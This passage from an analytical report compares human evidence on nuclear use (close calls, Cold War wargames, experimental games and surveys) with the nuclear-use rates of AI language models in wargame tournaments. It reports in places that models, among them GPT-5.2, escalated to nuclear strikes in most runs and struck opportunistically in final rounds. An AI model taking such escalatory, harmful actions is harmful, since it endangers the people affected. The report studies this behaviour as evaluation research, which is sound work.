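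Baum and colleagues describe how Hellman tried in 2008 to get around the lack of data by dividing the path to nuclear war into steps. Hellman estimated that events that could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis occur about 0.06 times a year, and that a third of them become such a crisis. Both figures come from history, but from only three events. Hellman then assumed that 10% to 50% of these crises would lead to nuclear use. Multiplying the three figures gives a rate of nuclear use of about 0.2% to 1% a year. A fourth step covers the chance that nuclear use becomes all-out war. Each game in Payne's tournament begins with a crisis already under way, so it corresponds to the third step, for which Hellman had no historical rate.

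### What crisis datasets add

Political scientists also have much larger collections of crises, most of which never came near nuclear use. The International Crisis Behavior project describes crises since the end of the First World War, including what triggered each one and how violent it became. The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset covers cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another.

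Unlike lists of close calls, these datasets include conflicts that turned out differently, so researchers can compare how often pairs of states go to war when both, one or neither has nuclear weapons. Bennett summarises three studies of this kind. Michael Horowitz found that states are more likely to challenge others, and to be challenged, soon after they acquire nuclear weapons, and that the effect fades with time. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal concluded that opponents of nuclear-armed states hold back from violence, but that the overall number of crises does not change. Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear-armed states are less likely than other pairs to fight a major war but more likely to have smaller military disputes.

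Nuclear weapons may not be the cause of these differences, because a government with a dangerous rival has more reason to build them. India and Pakistan fought three wars before either had openly tested a usable weapon. Statistical controls can remove some of this bias, but only for factors that researchers have measured.

No analysis of these datasets can estimate what makes nuclear use more likely, because no crisis after 1945 led to it. The datasets are more promising for the lower part of the escalation ladder. Researchers could count how often disputes that began with threats led to fighting, and how often one side gave in. The rate of giving in would be especially useful, since none of the models in Payne's tournament made a concession. Researchers would have to match real disputes to the tournament's crises carefully, because most real disputes are much less serious.

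### One run of history

Many accounts of close calls claim that Petrov or Arkhipov prevented a war. To test the causal claim about Petrov, a researcher would need a comparison condition in which another officer was on duty for the same alarm on the same night, preferably repeated many times with many officers. No such condition exists, because the events happened only once and nobody assigned officers to alarms at random.

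Bennett shows how hard it is to attach a probability to a close call. On the submarine B-59, Arkhipov was reportedly the only one of three senior officers who at first opposed preparing the nuclear torpedo. Bennett asks whether the odds of nuclear use were therefore one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. We can't work out the odds from the two-to-one split without knowing how often a captain with that much support would fire. We also don't know how American commanders would have responded if the captain had fired.

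The other three submarines in the group also carried nuclear torpedoes, and none of them fired, although Arkhipov was not on board. This is only weak evidence that B-59 would not have fired without him, because the other submarines were in different places and their captains may not have come under the same pressure as Savitsky.

Another problem is that no known false alarm has led to nuclear use, so the historical outcomes cannot show which conditions make an alarm more dangerous. Bennett separates false alarms in quiet periods from those in crises and gives good reasons to fear the second kind more. In a crisis, forces are already on alert, some safeguards are relaxed, and leaders have less time and are readier to believe that an attack has begun. Few specialists would disagree that alarms in crises are more dangerous, but the outcomes cannot confirm it. They also cannot show whether calm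 officers are safer than impulsive ones, or whether generals are more dangerous than presidents.

Researchers can get some variation by measuring a step before the decision to launch. Baum and colleagues describe a model by Barrett and others of how false alarms move through the American conference calls. Some alarms stopped at the first conference and some went to the second. Historians could compare alarms in quiet periods with alarms in crises by how far they went, whether aircraft took off and how long it took to cancel the alert. A human baseline of this kind is feasible, at least for the United States, but it would measure how people handle warnings, not how often they would start a nuclear war.

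### Negative cases and process tracing

Bennett proposes comparing the crises in which leaders contemplated nuclear use with negative cases, which are similar situations in which they did not. A fishing dispute between two friendly states would be useless as a comparison, since nobody would expect leaders to consider nuclear weapons. A good negative case is a costly or losing war against an opponent that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

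Bennett's possible examples include Britain in the Falklands War of 1982 and Israel under Iraqi missile attack in 1991. A historian could ask why American commanders studied nuclear options during the siege of Khe Sanh in Vietnam in 1968, while the British government apparently did not in 1982. The reason might be how close each side was to defeat, who gave the advice, or how much the norm against nuclear use had strengthened by then. With only a few cases, several of these explanations are likely to fit equally well.

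A negative case may also have to be reclassified when an archive opens, because leaders may have considered nuclear use in secret even if there is no public evidence that they did. The Falklands War is hard to classify. According to Baum and colleagues, two British aircraft carriers sailed with nuclear depth charges, and the War Cabinet considered removing them but decided that this would take too long. Bennett therefore names the war both as a possible negative case for deliberate use and as a case of accidental risk.

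Negative cases do allow one comparison with the AI experiments. In all 21 of Payne's games, at least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, so every game would probably meet Bennett's standard for contemplated use. Leaders have met that standard in only some real crises. With a complete set of similar crises, researchers could estimate how often leaders consider using nuclear weapons and compare that rate, which would be above zero, with the models' 100%. The comparison would cover a much earlier stage than nuclear use.

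The second remedy, process tracing, means following the evidence through a single case to see whether a suspected cause led to the outcome. Suppose one historian thinks Khrushchev removed the missiles from Cuba because he feared war, and another thinks he did it because of Kennedy's secret offer on Turkey. The Soviet notes record the decision to remove the missiles before the report of the offer. If that order is three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, a reader who thought the two equally likely should now think the first three times as likely as the second. Bennett calls this reasoning, which works even with one case, Bayesian logic, after the rule for updating probabilities as evidence comes in.

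Researchers can also use process tracing to compare people within a crisis. Bennett observes that military leaders seem to have been more willing than civilian leaders to use nuclear weapons over Berlin in 1948, in Korea, over Cuba and in Vietnam. The generals and politicians faced the same enemy at the same time, so the situation cannot explain the difference. Their jobs might, since generals have a duty to offer military options and presidents have to choose among them. Still, the pattern is a good reason for wargame researchers to report officers' and civilians' results separately.

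Neither remedy gives a rate of nuclear use. Process tracing may show how Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a settlement, but not how many other pairs of leaders would have done the same. Bennett expects case studies to set a lower bound on the risk and to identify paths to nuclear use that deserve attention, but doubts they will give precise estimates.

### Prudence or luck

Tertrais attributes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 mainly to prudence. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been responsible and careful, and that the world was never really on the brink. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the list with Lewis, disagrees, arguing in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that too much confidence in our ability to control nuclear crises is itself a danger. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky.

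*What Luck Has to Do With It* (Kalanyos, 2025) reviews this debate and defines luck as what happens when a dangerous event gets past the safeguards and something nobody had planned for stops it from getting worse. Several officials came to believe that luck played a part in nuclear crises, including Robert McNamara, who argued against the idea until late in life. Scott Sagan, who studied American nuclear accidents, accepted that luck helped in the Cuban missile crisis but did not want to overstate its role. Kalanyos criticises authors who turn luck into a probability, because nobody can predict or calculate luck in this sense.

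If luck can't be calculated, it can't be part of a numerical baseline. But historians can ask how many safeguards were left in each case and whether a small change would have altered the result. Petrov's report was probably only one of several barriers to war, which supports Tertrais's view. But on B-59, if Ketov's account is right, the safeguard was where a signalman happened to be standing, which is what Pelopidas means by luck.

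The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the argument either. If each of Bennett's 12 contexts had a 1% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through them all without it was 89%. If each had a 10% chance, the figure was 28%. The outcome was therefore about three times as likely under the lower risk, which is too small a difference to change the mind of anyone with good reasons for believing the higher one. Both sides also credit human judgement, but they disagree about whether it is dependable.

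An AI experiment can test dependability much more directly, because researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times and count how often the model holds back, whereas Petrov and Kennedy each faced their crisis only once. A model that used nuclear weapons in 5% of its runs could quite possibly be safer than some of the people who got through the Cold War without using them.

### The missing observers

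Payne suggests that survivorship bias may explain the contrast between the models and real leaders. Payne writes that the historical record covers only 80 years and that "we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use". The nuclear taboo may look strong because it has never been under enough pressure to break.

In Payne's deadline games, models were told that their state was about to be destroyed or defeated. Few real leaders of nuclear-armed states have been under that pressure. This difference between the situations is separate from survivorship bias, which distorts the record only if the missing cases would have left nobody to write about them. Nuclear use does not always do that. Historians have studied Hiroshima and Nagasaki in great detail, and if a Soviet officer had fired one tactical weapon at an American ship in 1962, historians would very probably have survived to write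 about it.

The size of the bias depends on *q*, the share of cases of nuclear use that would lead to a war that left no observers. If a crisis leads to nuclear use with probability *p*, it ends without nuclear use with probability 1 − *p*. Among crises that leave observers, the share that end without nuclear use is higher, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *pq*). For Bennett's 12 contexts, the highest rate of nuclear use not ruled out rises from 22% to 24% if *q* is 10%, and to 36% if *q* is 50%. It would reach 76%, the bottom of the range for Payne's models, only if *q* were about 91%. Survivorship bias could therefore hide a good deal of risk, but it can explain the gap between people and models only if almost any nuclear use would have left nobody to record it.

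The same reasoning appears in a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom about disasters that could end humanity, such as asteroid impacts. They called the effect an "anthropic shadow". Suppose a type of disaster has a 50% chance of occurring in each period and kills every observer in 90% of cases. Survivors will find that it occurred in only about 9% of past periods. The historical record understates the danger more for deadlier disasters. Baum and colleagues cite the paper when explaining why the historical frequency of nuclear war is a poor guide to its probability.

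Later critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that the shadow biases our estimates. They argue that survival is itself evidence about the risk. A prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed could not have lived to observe any other outcome. The prisoner could still sensibly suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, because survival is far more likely if they did. In the same way, surviving 12 nuclear crises makes it more likely that such crises are fairly safe.

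Ćirković and colleagues take the existence of observers for granted before looking at the evidence, so they divide by the chance of survival. Thomas and other critics count survival as part of the evidence. The critics seem to have the better argument, because someone in 1945 who expected nuclear crises to be deadly should have been surprised to be alive in 1990. If they are right, no correction is needed and the limit for Bennett's 12 contexts goes back to 22%, whatever the value of *q*.

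## What officials did in Cold War wargames

Cold War wargames avoid the survivorship bias that complicates the history of real crises, because games that ended in nuclear war could leave records just as peaceful ones did. From the late 1950s, senior American officials and officers took part in these games and afterwards discussed why they had acted as they did.

### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, the mathematics and social science divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, each designed a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two games, reports that players used nuclear weapons repeatedly in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists'.

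The mathematicians wanted to test strategies in a game with strict rules. Players jointly managed 19 countries, traded five commodities, formed alliances, sabotaged one another and could fight with conventional or atomic weapons. In one game the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs early on, and a third player, who ran an imaginary Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two simulated years and ended when atomic war broke out.

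The rules may have encouraged players to strike first. A table converted each hydrogen bomb attack into fixed losses. In one set of cases, a country that had not yet been attacked that year could destroy 50% of its target's capital and 30% of its population, while a country that had already been attacked could destroy only 30% of the capital and 15% of the population. Striking first halved the share of a player's own population that would die in retaliation, so players who expected a war had a good reason to attack first.

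RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous because it left out culture, psychology and most of politics. In their own game, players had to use their judgement and their knowledge of a country's history. W. P. Davison later wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility" and became extremely cautious. Some of them had called for bold policies in print and criticised Western leaders for timidity, but behaved much like those leaders once they had to make the decisions.

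*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. Realism is a plausible cause, but the games also differed in other ways. The mathematicians' game rewarded striking first and let everyone see each other's boards. The players probably differed too, since only one political scientist took part in the mathematicians' game. To isolate the effect of realism, RAND would have had to assign players to the two games at random. RAND recorded the mathematicians' whole two-week game in 1954, but researchers can't use the recordings to settle the question now because RAND no longer has a machine that can play them.

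### How the Pentagon's games worked

The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the State Department and the Pentagon. MIT credits Lincoln Bloomfield, a professor there, with much of the modern method. Bloomfield (1959) said in *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the US Army War College, that the political exercise was still so new that people raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games.

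The organisers of a political-military game wrote a scenario about an imaginary crisis and divided the players into teams, usually one for each government. Each team discussed its moves, and the control team then sent back an updated scenario. After a few rounds, the players met to explain and criticise what they had done. They had no fixed ladder of options, and they normally played each scenario only once.

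Officers and civilians from several agencies played two games, BETA I and BETA II, in the Pentagon in April and May 1967. According to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma II 67 and Beta I Game Report*, the games explored what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union deployed new strategic weapons, especially missile defences.

Some players had dealt with real nuclear crises or soon would. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019), a review of Pauly's research on these games, mentions McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, had taken part in games that Thomas Schelling designed a few months before the crisis. During the crisis, he remarked that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are".

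Such senior players later became rare. Drawing on his experience as a senior Pentagon official from 2018 to 2020, Anderson (2022) writes in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* that senior civilians seldom take part in the Defense Department's wargames and that a colonel or an even more junior officer often plays their role. The early games are therefore unusually good evidence of how people near the top of government reasoned.

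However, officials' decisions in a game did not determine what the government did. The Sigma games of 1962 to 1967 examined American options in Vietnam. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the games consistently indicated that strategic bombing would lead to a costly quagmire, but there is little evidence that they changed any key American decision. A researcher who used the Sigma games as a baseline for the Johnson administration would have expected its policy to show more doubt about bombing than it did.

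### Pauly's 26 games

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) is the most systematic study of these records. It covers 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and draws on both declassified and unclassified files. The opponents had nuclear weapons in some games but not in others.

The players were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Pauly writes in his summary that participants decided not to launch nuclear attacks. Michaels, a scholar of nuclear strategy who cites the study, says more cautiously that nuclear escalation did not feature in many of the games. It may have featured in others, so the record does not establish that players showed restraint in all 26 games.

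Pauly also searched the files for the reasons players gave. He sorted their statements into five categories, following a method that Nina Tannenwald had used to look for "taboo talk" in historical documents. The table uses the counts that Ludvik reports.

| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it | Games in which it was the only reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 | 5 |
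| Practicality: conventional weapons would do, or would work better | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation: use would damage a leader's or country's standing | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics: use would be wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent: use would break a long tradition | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are counts of games, so one player's remark can count as much as a reason that a whole team accepted. Pauly concludes that fear of retaliation, concern about reputation and a preference for conventional weapons best explain the players' reluctance.

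According to Michaels, Pauly also found that players held back when they thought the president opposed nuclear use. In the game EPSILON 72, one participant reported "grave uncertainty" about whether political leaders would agree to a nuclear strike, even if the fighting grew into a bigger war. Officials who reason this way are partly predicting their president's decision, so their restraint depends on who is president. A game with the same players might have ended differently under a president they considered more willing to use nuclear weapons.

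Ludvik praises the study but objects that it gives too little detail about the scenarios. The appendix describes POLEX I, the first game in the set, only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, nobody would have expected NATO to use nuclear weapons. If Soviet and NATO forces were already fighting, the players' restraint would be much more informative. This objection matters for a baseline because a rate of nuclear use is hard to interpret without knowing how much pressure the players were under.

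Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON 72, players said that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited action they faced, and that nobody could promise a nuclear strike would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, but the first point sounds more like practicality. In another game, DETEX, the American team could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded the passage as ambiguous, while Ludvik thinks practicality would also fit. Recoding a few passages could easily change the order of the top three reasons, but it would be very unlikely to make ethics the most common.

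A third objection concerns which reasons actually stopped players. Ludvik argues that reasons other than deterrence and practicality may work only in combination with them, because only those two ever appear alone. That is possible, but people often give several reasons when one would have been enough. The table shows the reasons players thought worth giving to colleagues, which is weaker evidence of what stopped them.

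### The missing moral arguments

If a strong nuclear taboo had restrained these officials, Ludvik would expect clear signs of it in their discussions. They made almost no ethical arguments, which counts against the taboo, as does the lack of moral objections to nuclear weapons in the records of the Cuban missile crisis.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests instead that someone who found a nuclear strike repugnant might have told colleagues that it was impractical. Nuclear strategists spoke in technical terms, which made moral concerns sound emotional and inexpert. The surviving records of RAND's social science game contain no explicit moral arguments, although its players appear to have been horrified by what they might do.

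The practical arguments against escalation in EPSILON 72 and DETEX seem to be more than a polite cover for moral discomfort, because they respond to details of the situation. The players wanted to know whether a strike would stop the next attack and what political objective would be left after escalation. Transcripts can't rule out that these arguments were a cover, but practical doubts probably account for much of the restraint in those games, even if moral discomfort made players more willing to accept them.

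DETEX also tested restraint harder than most games did. According to the passage Ludvik quotes, its designers had tried "to maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small tactical weapons, but the players still saw no good use for them. Their restraint is stronger evidence of caution than restraint in a mild crisis, because the game was designed to encourage the use of these weapons.

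### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, the best-known Cold War wargame, ended very differently. The National Defense University in Washington ran it in June 1983. According to the Hoover Institution's entry for the game's records, it was a large-scale effort that included participants from the State Department and the CIA, teams from many of the major military commands, and officers nominated by each of the service chiefs. The organisers also built into the scenario some issues that interested the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

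Most of the dramatic details come from later accounts. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that the game ended in a nuclear exchange and a ruined world, and that the last message read, "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Jones (2026) puts the death toll at 500 million and attributes it to players following official doctrine. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a comment on a New York Times article about the game, finds the rapid escalation unsurprising, arguing that escalation has no natural stopping point once a state adds nuclear weapons to a conventional war.

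These accounts appeared about 40 years after the game. They are probably right that it ended in a major nuclear war, but the figure of 500 million deaths is weak evidence of how the players behaved. Players decide whether to launch, and the organisers estimate how many people the weapons would kill. The same decision could lead to a much lower estimate if the organisers made different assumptions about targets or fallout.

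If Jones is right that the players followed doctrine, the result of Proud Prophet is evidence about that doctrine. Teams from military commands would naturally carry out the plans their commands had prepared. A president in a real war could reject those plans, as Kennedy rejected the air strike that his military advisers favoured in 1962. Still, Proud Prophet is a counterexample to Pauly's games, because it shows that officials and officers did not always stop short of nuclear war in wargames.

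The game also fell outside the period Pauly studied, so it does not contradict the findings. By 1983 the weapons, war plans and players had all changed. Because the game was played only once, historians cannot tell which of these changes mattered, or whether a second group would have ended the same war earlier.

Rautenbach credits Proud Prophet with helping to turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The claim is plausible, but confirming it would require documents from the following months showing that officials changed a plan because of the game. The Sigma games are a reason for caution, since their striking results left policy much as it was.

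### Why nuclear use is common in scenarios

Nuclear weapons appear constantly in military scenarios, but no state has used one in war since 1945. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) attributes much of this contrast to the purpose of the scenarios. Planners usually write them to work out what happens after a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, so they assume the decision and give little thought to how the leader reached it.

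Michaels' main example is a scenario that American strategists debated throughout the 1970s. In it, the Soviet Union destroys American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, then threatens American cities unless the United States accepts a ceasefire. Supporters of new weapons such as the MX missile cited this scenario. Critics mostly replied with technical points, for example that thousands of American warheads would survive. Few people on either side asked what the Soviet leaders would want badly enough to take such a risk. The answers Michaels found were vague, such as forcing the United States out of Europe.

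Michaels thinks a plausible scenario has to answer political questions as well as technical ones. Its designer should explain why nuclear weapons would achieve the leaders' goal better than other means, and what extreme circumstances ended a long record of non-use. The designer should also identify who has the authority to order their use, and show that the leaders have considered how the world would look afterwards.

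When players had to deal with the politics themselves, it could be hard to bring them close to nuclear war. Schelling ran games about Berlin during the 1961 crisis. One began with an uprising in East Berlin and West German police rushing to help. Carl Kaysen, who took part, recalled that whatever new information Schelling introduced, "we damped it down". Schelling said the most impressive thing about the games was how difficult it was to keep the crisis going. Another strategist, William Kaufmann, complained that "nobody on the Allied side was ever willing to do anything".

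Herman Kahn got a similar result from a panel of experts in 1977. In the scenario he gave them, Soviet leaders feared an American first strike and had a chance to carry out a largely successful one of their own. The panel concluded that they would not take the risk, because even a limited and disorganised American response might do too much damage.

Michaels writes that where players did use nuclear weapons, designers had often stretched the realism of the scenario to meet their clients' demands. A client who pays to learn how an air base would operate after a nuclear strike needs the game to include one, even if the players are reluctant to launch it. The designer can write the strike into the opening situation, which makes nuclear use an input to the game. Alternatively, the control team can keep making the crisis worse until a team launches, in which case the launch partly reflects the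 control team's persistence.

A recent example is *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham, 2024), a Center for Strategic and International Studies report on 15 runs of a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to failing. According to a copy of the report at The Republic of Agora (2024), players acted as operational commanders, and the study minimised political factors and "did not address the likelihood of nuclear use". Someone could still publish the share of runs in which players used nuclear weapons as a human rate, but the study did not try to estimate that rate.

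Realistic scenarios could fail Michaels' political test. Kahn argued that unlikely scenarios deserve attention because history is full of wars that would have seemed implausible beforehand. When he asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, the result seemed too implausible. Michaels replies that anyone predicting a break with past behaviour should at least explain what has changed. That is reasonable for a deliberate decision by a head of state, but the test also assumes that nuclear use requires such a decision. The captain of the submarine B-59 could have fired a nuclear torpedo without any order from Moscow.

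Payne's tournament answers some of Michaels' questions, because its leaders had a territorial goal, the authority to order a strike and, in some games, a deadline. But its scoring gave the models little reason to think about the world after a nuclear war, whereas some officials in EPSILON 72 asked what political objectives would still be worth having.

### Why the games give no single human rate

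A historian could try to calculate a human rate of nuclear use by dividing the number of games that included it by the total. If none of Pauly's 26 games included nuclear use, the method used earlier for close calls would rule out rates above about 11%. If half of the scenarios were as undemanding as a repeat of Hungary in 1956, only 13 games would be relevant and the limit would rise to about 21%. Both limits are far below the rate in Payne's tournament, but some of the 26 games may have included nuclear use. Adding Proud Prophet and the RAND mathematicians' games would raise the rate by an amount that depends mainly on which games the historian included.

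The surviving records are not a random sample either. Ludvik explains that censors reviewing wargame files tend to withhold real data, such as the capabilities of weapons, but release the players' discussions. So historians can learn more about decisions in a game than about many real decisions. But a game that relied heavily on real war plans would contain more secrets than one about diplomacy, so its file might stay closed for longer. If so, games in which nuclear use was unlikely would be overrepresented in the open files.

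Some features of the games probably made players too warlike. Control teams could keep increasing the pressure, and players didn't face the consequences of a real war. Wargames also tend to bias players towards action, as League and Dawson note. Other features probably made players too cautious. Officials played in front of colleagues and sometimes superiors, who might hold a reckless decision against them when promotions came up. Reputation in Pauly's table instead means a country's or leader's standing after nuclear use, but a player who worried about either kind would make the same move. Nobody has measured how strong these effects were, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

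Who the players are also affects the result. Ludvik notes that Pauly's officials were much more cautious than the undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. Using the students rather than the officials as the human baseline would make AI models look safer. Only repeated games under controlled conditions can show how much of that difference comes from experience rather than from the scenarios or the presence of colleagues.

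The records are much more useful as a baseline for reasoning. Researchers could apply Pauly's five categories to what language models write when they decide against using nuclear weapons. In Payne's games without a deadline, for example, GPT-5.2 usually stayed below tactical nuclear use. A comparison with the officials' reasoning could show whether the model cited the risk of retaliation, doubts that a strike would work or moral objections. Several people should code each passage without knowing whether a human or a model wrote it, which would also address Ludvik's doubts about the original coding.

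Researchers would have to compare passages of similar length, because a model that writes several paragraphs on every turn has more chances to mention ethics than an official whose comments fill a few lines of a summary. They should also check whether a stated reason affects later choices. Players in DETEX rejected nuclear weapons even though the designers had made them attractive. A model that says a strike would be wrong but launches one when the scenario offers a better reward has matched only what such officials might say.

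## Repeated wargames and survey experiments with human players

Cold War officials normally played each scenario once, so nobody knows whether another group would have ended the same crisis differently. Researchers have recently run experimental wargames, playing one scenario dozens or hundreds of times with different people and changing a single factor between randomly assigned groups. This gives them the comparison condition that real close calls lack.

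In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) set out requirements for experimental wargames besides random assignment: other researchers must be able to repeat the game, it must record what players do, and its rules must not nudge players towards the result the experimenter expects. Traditional wargames are hard to repeat because a control team judges what each move leads to. Letchford and colleagues designed their game, SIGNAL, to use fixed rules instead.

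This method takes a lot of people's time. Five players who spend three hours agreeing on two plans produce one answer per scenario. If teams use nuclear weapons 9% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 18% requires about 220 teams in each of two groups, or about 2,200 people in total. Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, collected about 380,000 answers from eight language models. Playing online only partly solves this problem. A self-described nuclear nerd who reviewed SIGNAL in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*Video game review*, 2019) found the tutorial long and confusing and no opponents on the server. The organisers had scheduled times for people to meet online, but all were during working hours.

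Experimental games also give up some realism. In early tests of SIGNAL, players behaved differently if a fictional country even looked like a real one, so the designers avoided familiar coastlines and did not include a red country. These choices make the results easier to interpret as an experiment but harder to apply to real disputes.

### A hacked command system

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game played by 580 people in 115 teams, online and at universities, military colleges and other sites in the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

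Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State and chose a head of state and ministers from its members. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a disputed region, takes over the region and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State invades and is considering a nuclear first strike. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan using a list of 16 possible actions. The teams had no live opponent and did not find out what their plans led to, so the researchers could compare the plans directly.

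Schneider and colleagues studied the effect of hacking by randomly assigning teams to have an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both, or neither. An exploit let a team break into Other State's nuclear command system, which would probably stop Other State from launching for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that Other State could do the same to the team.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, although 33% put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, 81% put their nuclear forces on alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. All of the teams that used them had the exploit. Nuclear weapons were used by 21% of teams with only the exploit and 11% of teams with both.

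The 9% is only nine or ten teams. If the exploit had no effect, there would be at most about a 1 in 500 chance that all of them came from the half of the teams that had it. The exploit therefore probably made nuclear use more likely, but the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be due to chance.

Teams with the vulnerability held back, and several players wrote that they did so because their own weapons might not work. Many theorists had expected the vulnerability to be more dangerous than the exploit, because a state that fears losing control of its weapons might fire them first. The exploit made teams confident enough to plan attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. A little over 30% of the groups that had no exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway.

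The exploit weakened the threat of retaliation, so the result also fits the view that this threat is a large part of what restrains people. Still, about four in five teams that had only the exploit did not use nuclear weapons. In Touchent's board game, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons, GPT-5.2 launched every time. But the board game guaranteed victory and mentioned no victims, whereas the teams knew that their exploit might fail.

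The teams went on alert far more often than they used nuclear weapons, much as the models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark threatened far more often than they struck. A less reassuring similarity with AI games is that some teams, to protect themselves from hacking, gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or planned to automate the launch. The 9% figure excludes the risk of accidental war that such plans create, while Payne's rates include accidents by design.

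Playing in teams also affected the results. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. The rate of nuclear use might have been higher if researchers had counted what individuals wanted instead of what teams decided. A model playing a state alone has no teammates to overrule it.

### SIGNAL: nuclear weapons in a contest for points

SIGNAL stands for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands. Three players run fictional countries called Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has none but gets slightly better resources. Players score points over five rounds for building towns and bases, controlling resources and keeping their home territory.

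In each round, players first place tokens where they might act and lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether the action is nuclear, conventional or construction, so laying a nuclear card works as a threat. Players then take turns deciding which cards to play. They can also chat, trade, and form and break alliances.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. The players were recruited partly through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, which permanently destroy six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disables infrastructure.

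Reddie and Goldblum report the results as coefficients from a logistic regression, a model of how the odds of an event depend on other factors. A constant *b* in such a model corresponds to a probability of

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*))

Players used nuclear weapons in 310 of the 425 games. Adding smaller weapons to the high-yield ones made almost no difference. The constant for games with only high-yield weapons is 0.981, which gives a 73% probability of nuclear use. Adding the smaller weapons raises it by 0.021, which leaves the probability at 73%. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a true effect of several percentage points in either direction.

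This is the closest any human experiment has come to the 95% rate in Payne's tournament. If the 425 games were a random sample of similar games, the 95% confidence interval would run from 69% to 77%, slightly overlapping the models' interval, which starts at about 76%. People in this game crossed the nuclear threshold somewhat less often than the models did in theirs, but still did so in most games.

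The rules help to explain why. Letchford and colleagues did not add a special penalty for nuclear use, because it would have biased the behaviour they were studying. A nuclear card cost about as much as other military cards, and players had to create any taboo or threat of retaliation themselves. Players also knew when the game would end, so they could strike in the last round without fear of a reply. If the last round is excluded, the share of games with nuclear use falls to 63%, so in about one game in ten, players used nuclear weapons only in that round. GPT-5.2 did much the same in Payne's contest over mineral deposits. A known ending may tempt people as well as models, but SIGNAL always had five rounds, so it can't show how much difference the deadline made.

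The two rates still come from different games. SIGNAL is shorter than most of Payne's games, but each player can play up to eight cards in a round. It also counts electromagnetic pulse weapons as nuclear use, though they made up less than 4% of it. SIGNAL's rate is lower per player than per game. About 36% of the players with nuclear weapons were the first in their game to use them, a figure that leaves out the opponents who then replied in kind. In Payne's tournament, 76% of the seats reached tactical nuclear use, whether first or in reply.

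### The same question in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about situations modelled on the game. Respondents advised a leader as a crisis grew. First a rival planned a military base in a nearby country, then an unknown attacker carried out a cyberattack, and finally the state faced a nuclear threat. Respondents could recommend as many responses as they liked and then ranked them.

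Among respondents who had only high-yield weapons available, 33% recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64% of those who also had the smaller weapons. Fewer of the second group (20%) chose high-yield weapons, so the smaller weapons partly replaced the larger ones while roughly doubling nuclear use overall, whereas in the game the smaller weapons had made almost no difference.

One possible reason is that nuclear use was already so common in the game that a new weapon could add little. Another is that the survey gave respondents with the smaller weapons three nuclear options, and choosing any of them counted as nuclear use. If respondents pick several items from a list, they will pick a nuclear one more often when the list has more of them.

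The rankings support this second explanation. Only 9% of respondents with high-yield weapons and 15% of those with all three kinds ranked a nuclear option first, and the difference could be chance. The human rate taken from this one survey could therefore be anything from 9% to 64%, depending on which figure is used. Jensen and colleagues made each model pick one response, so their results should be compared with the first-choice rates, which are the lowest. Even these are well above the models' highest rate of nuclear use, 1.9%, though the scenarios were different.

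### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

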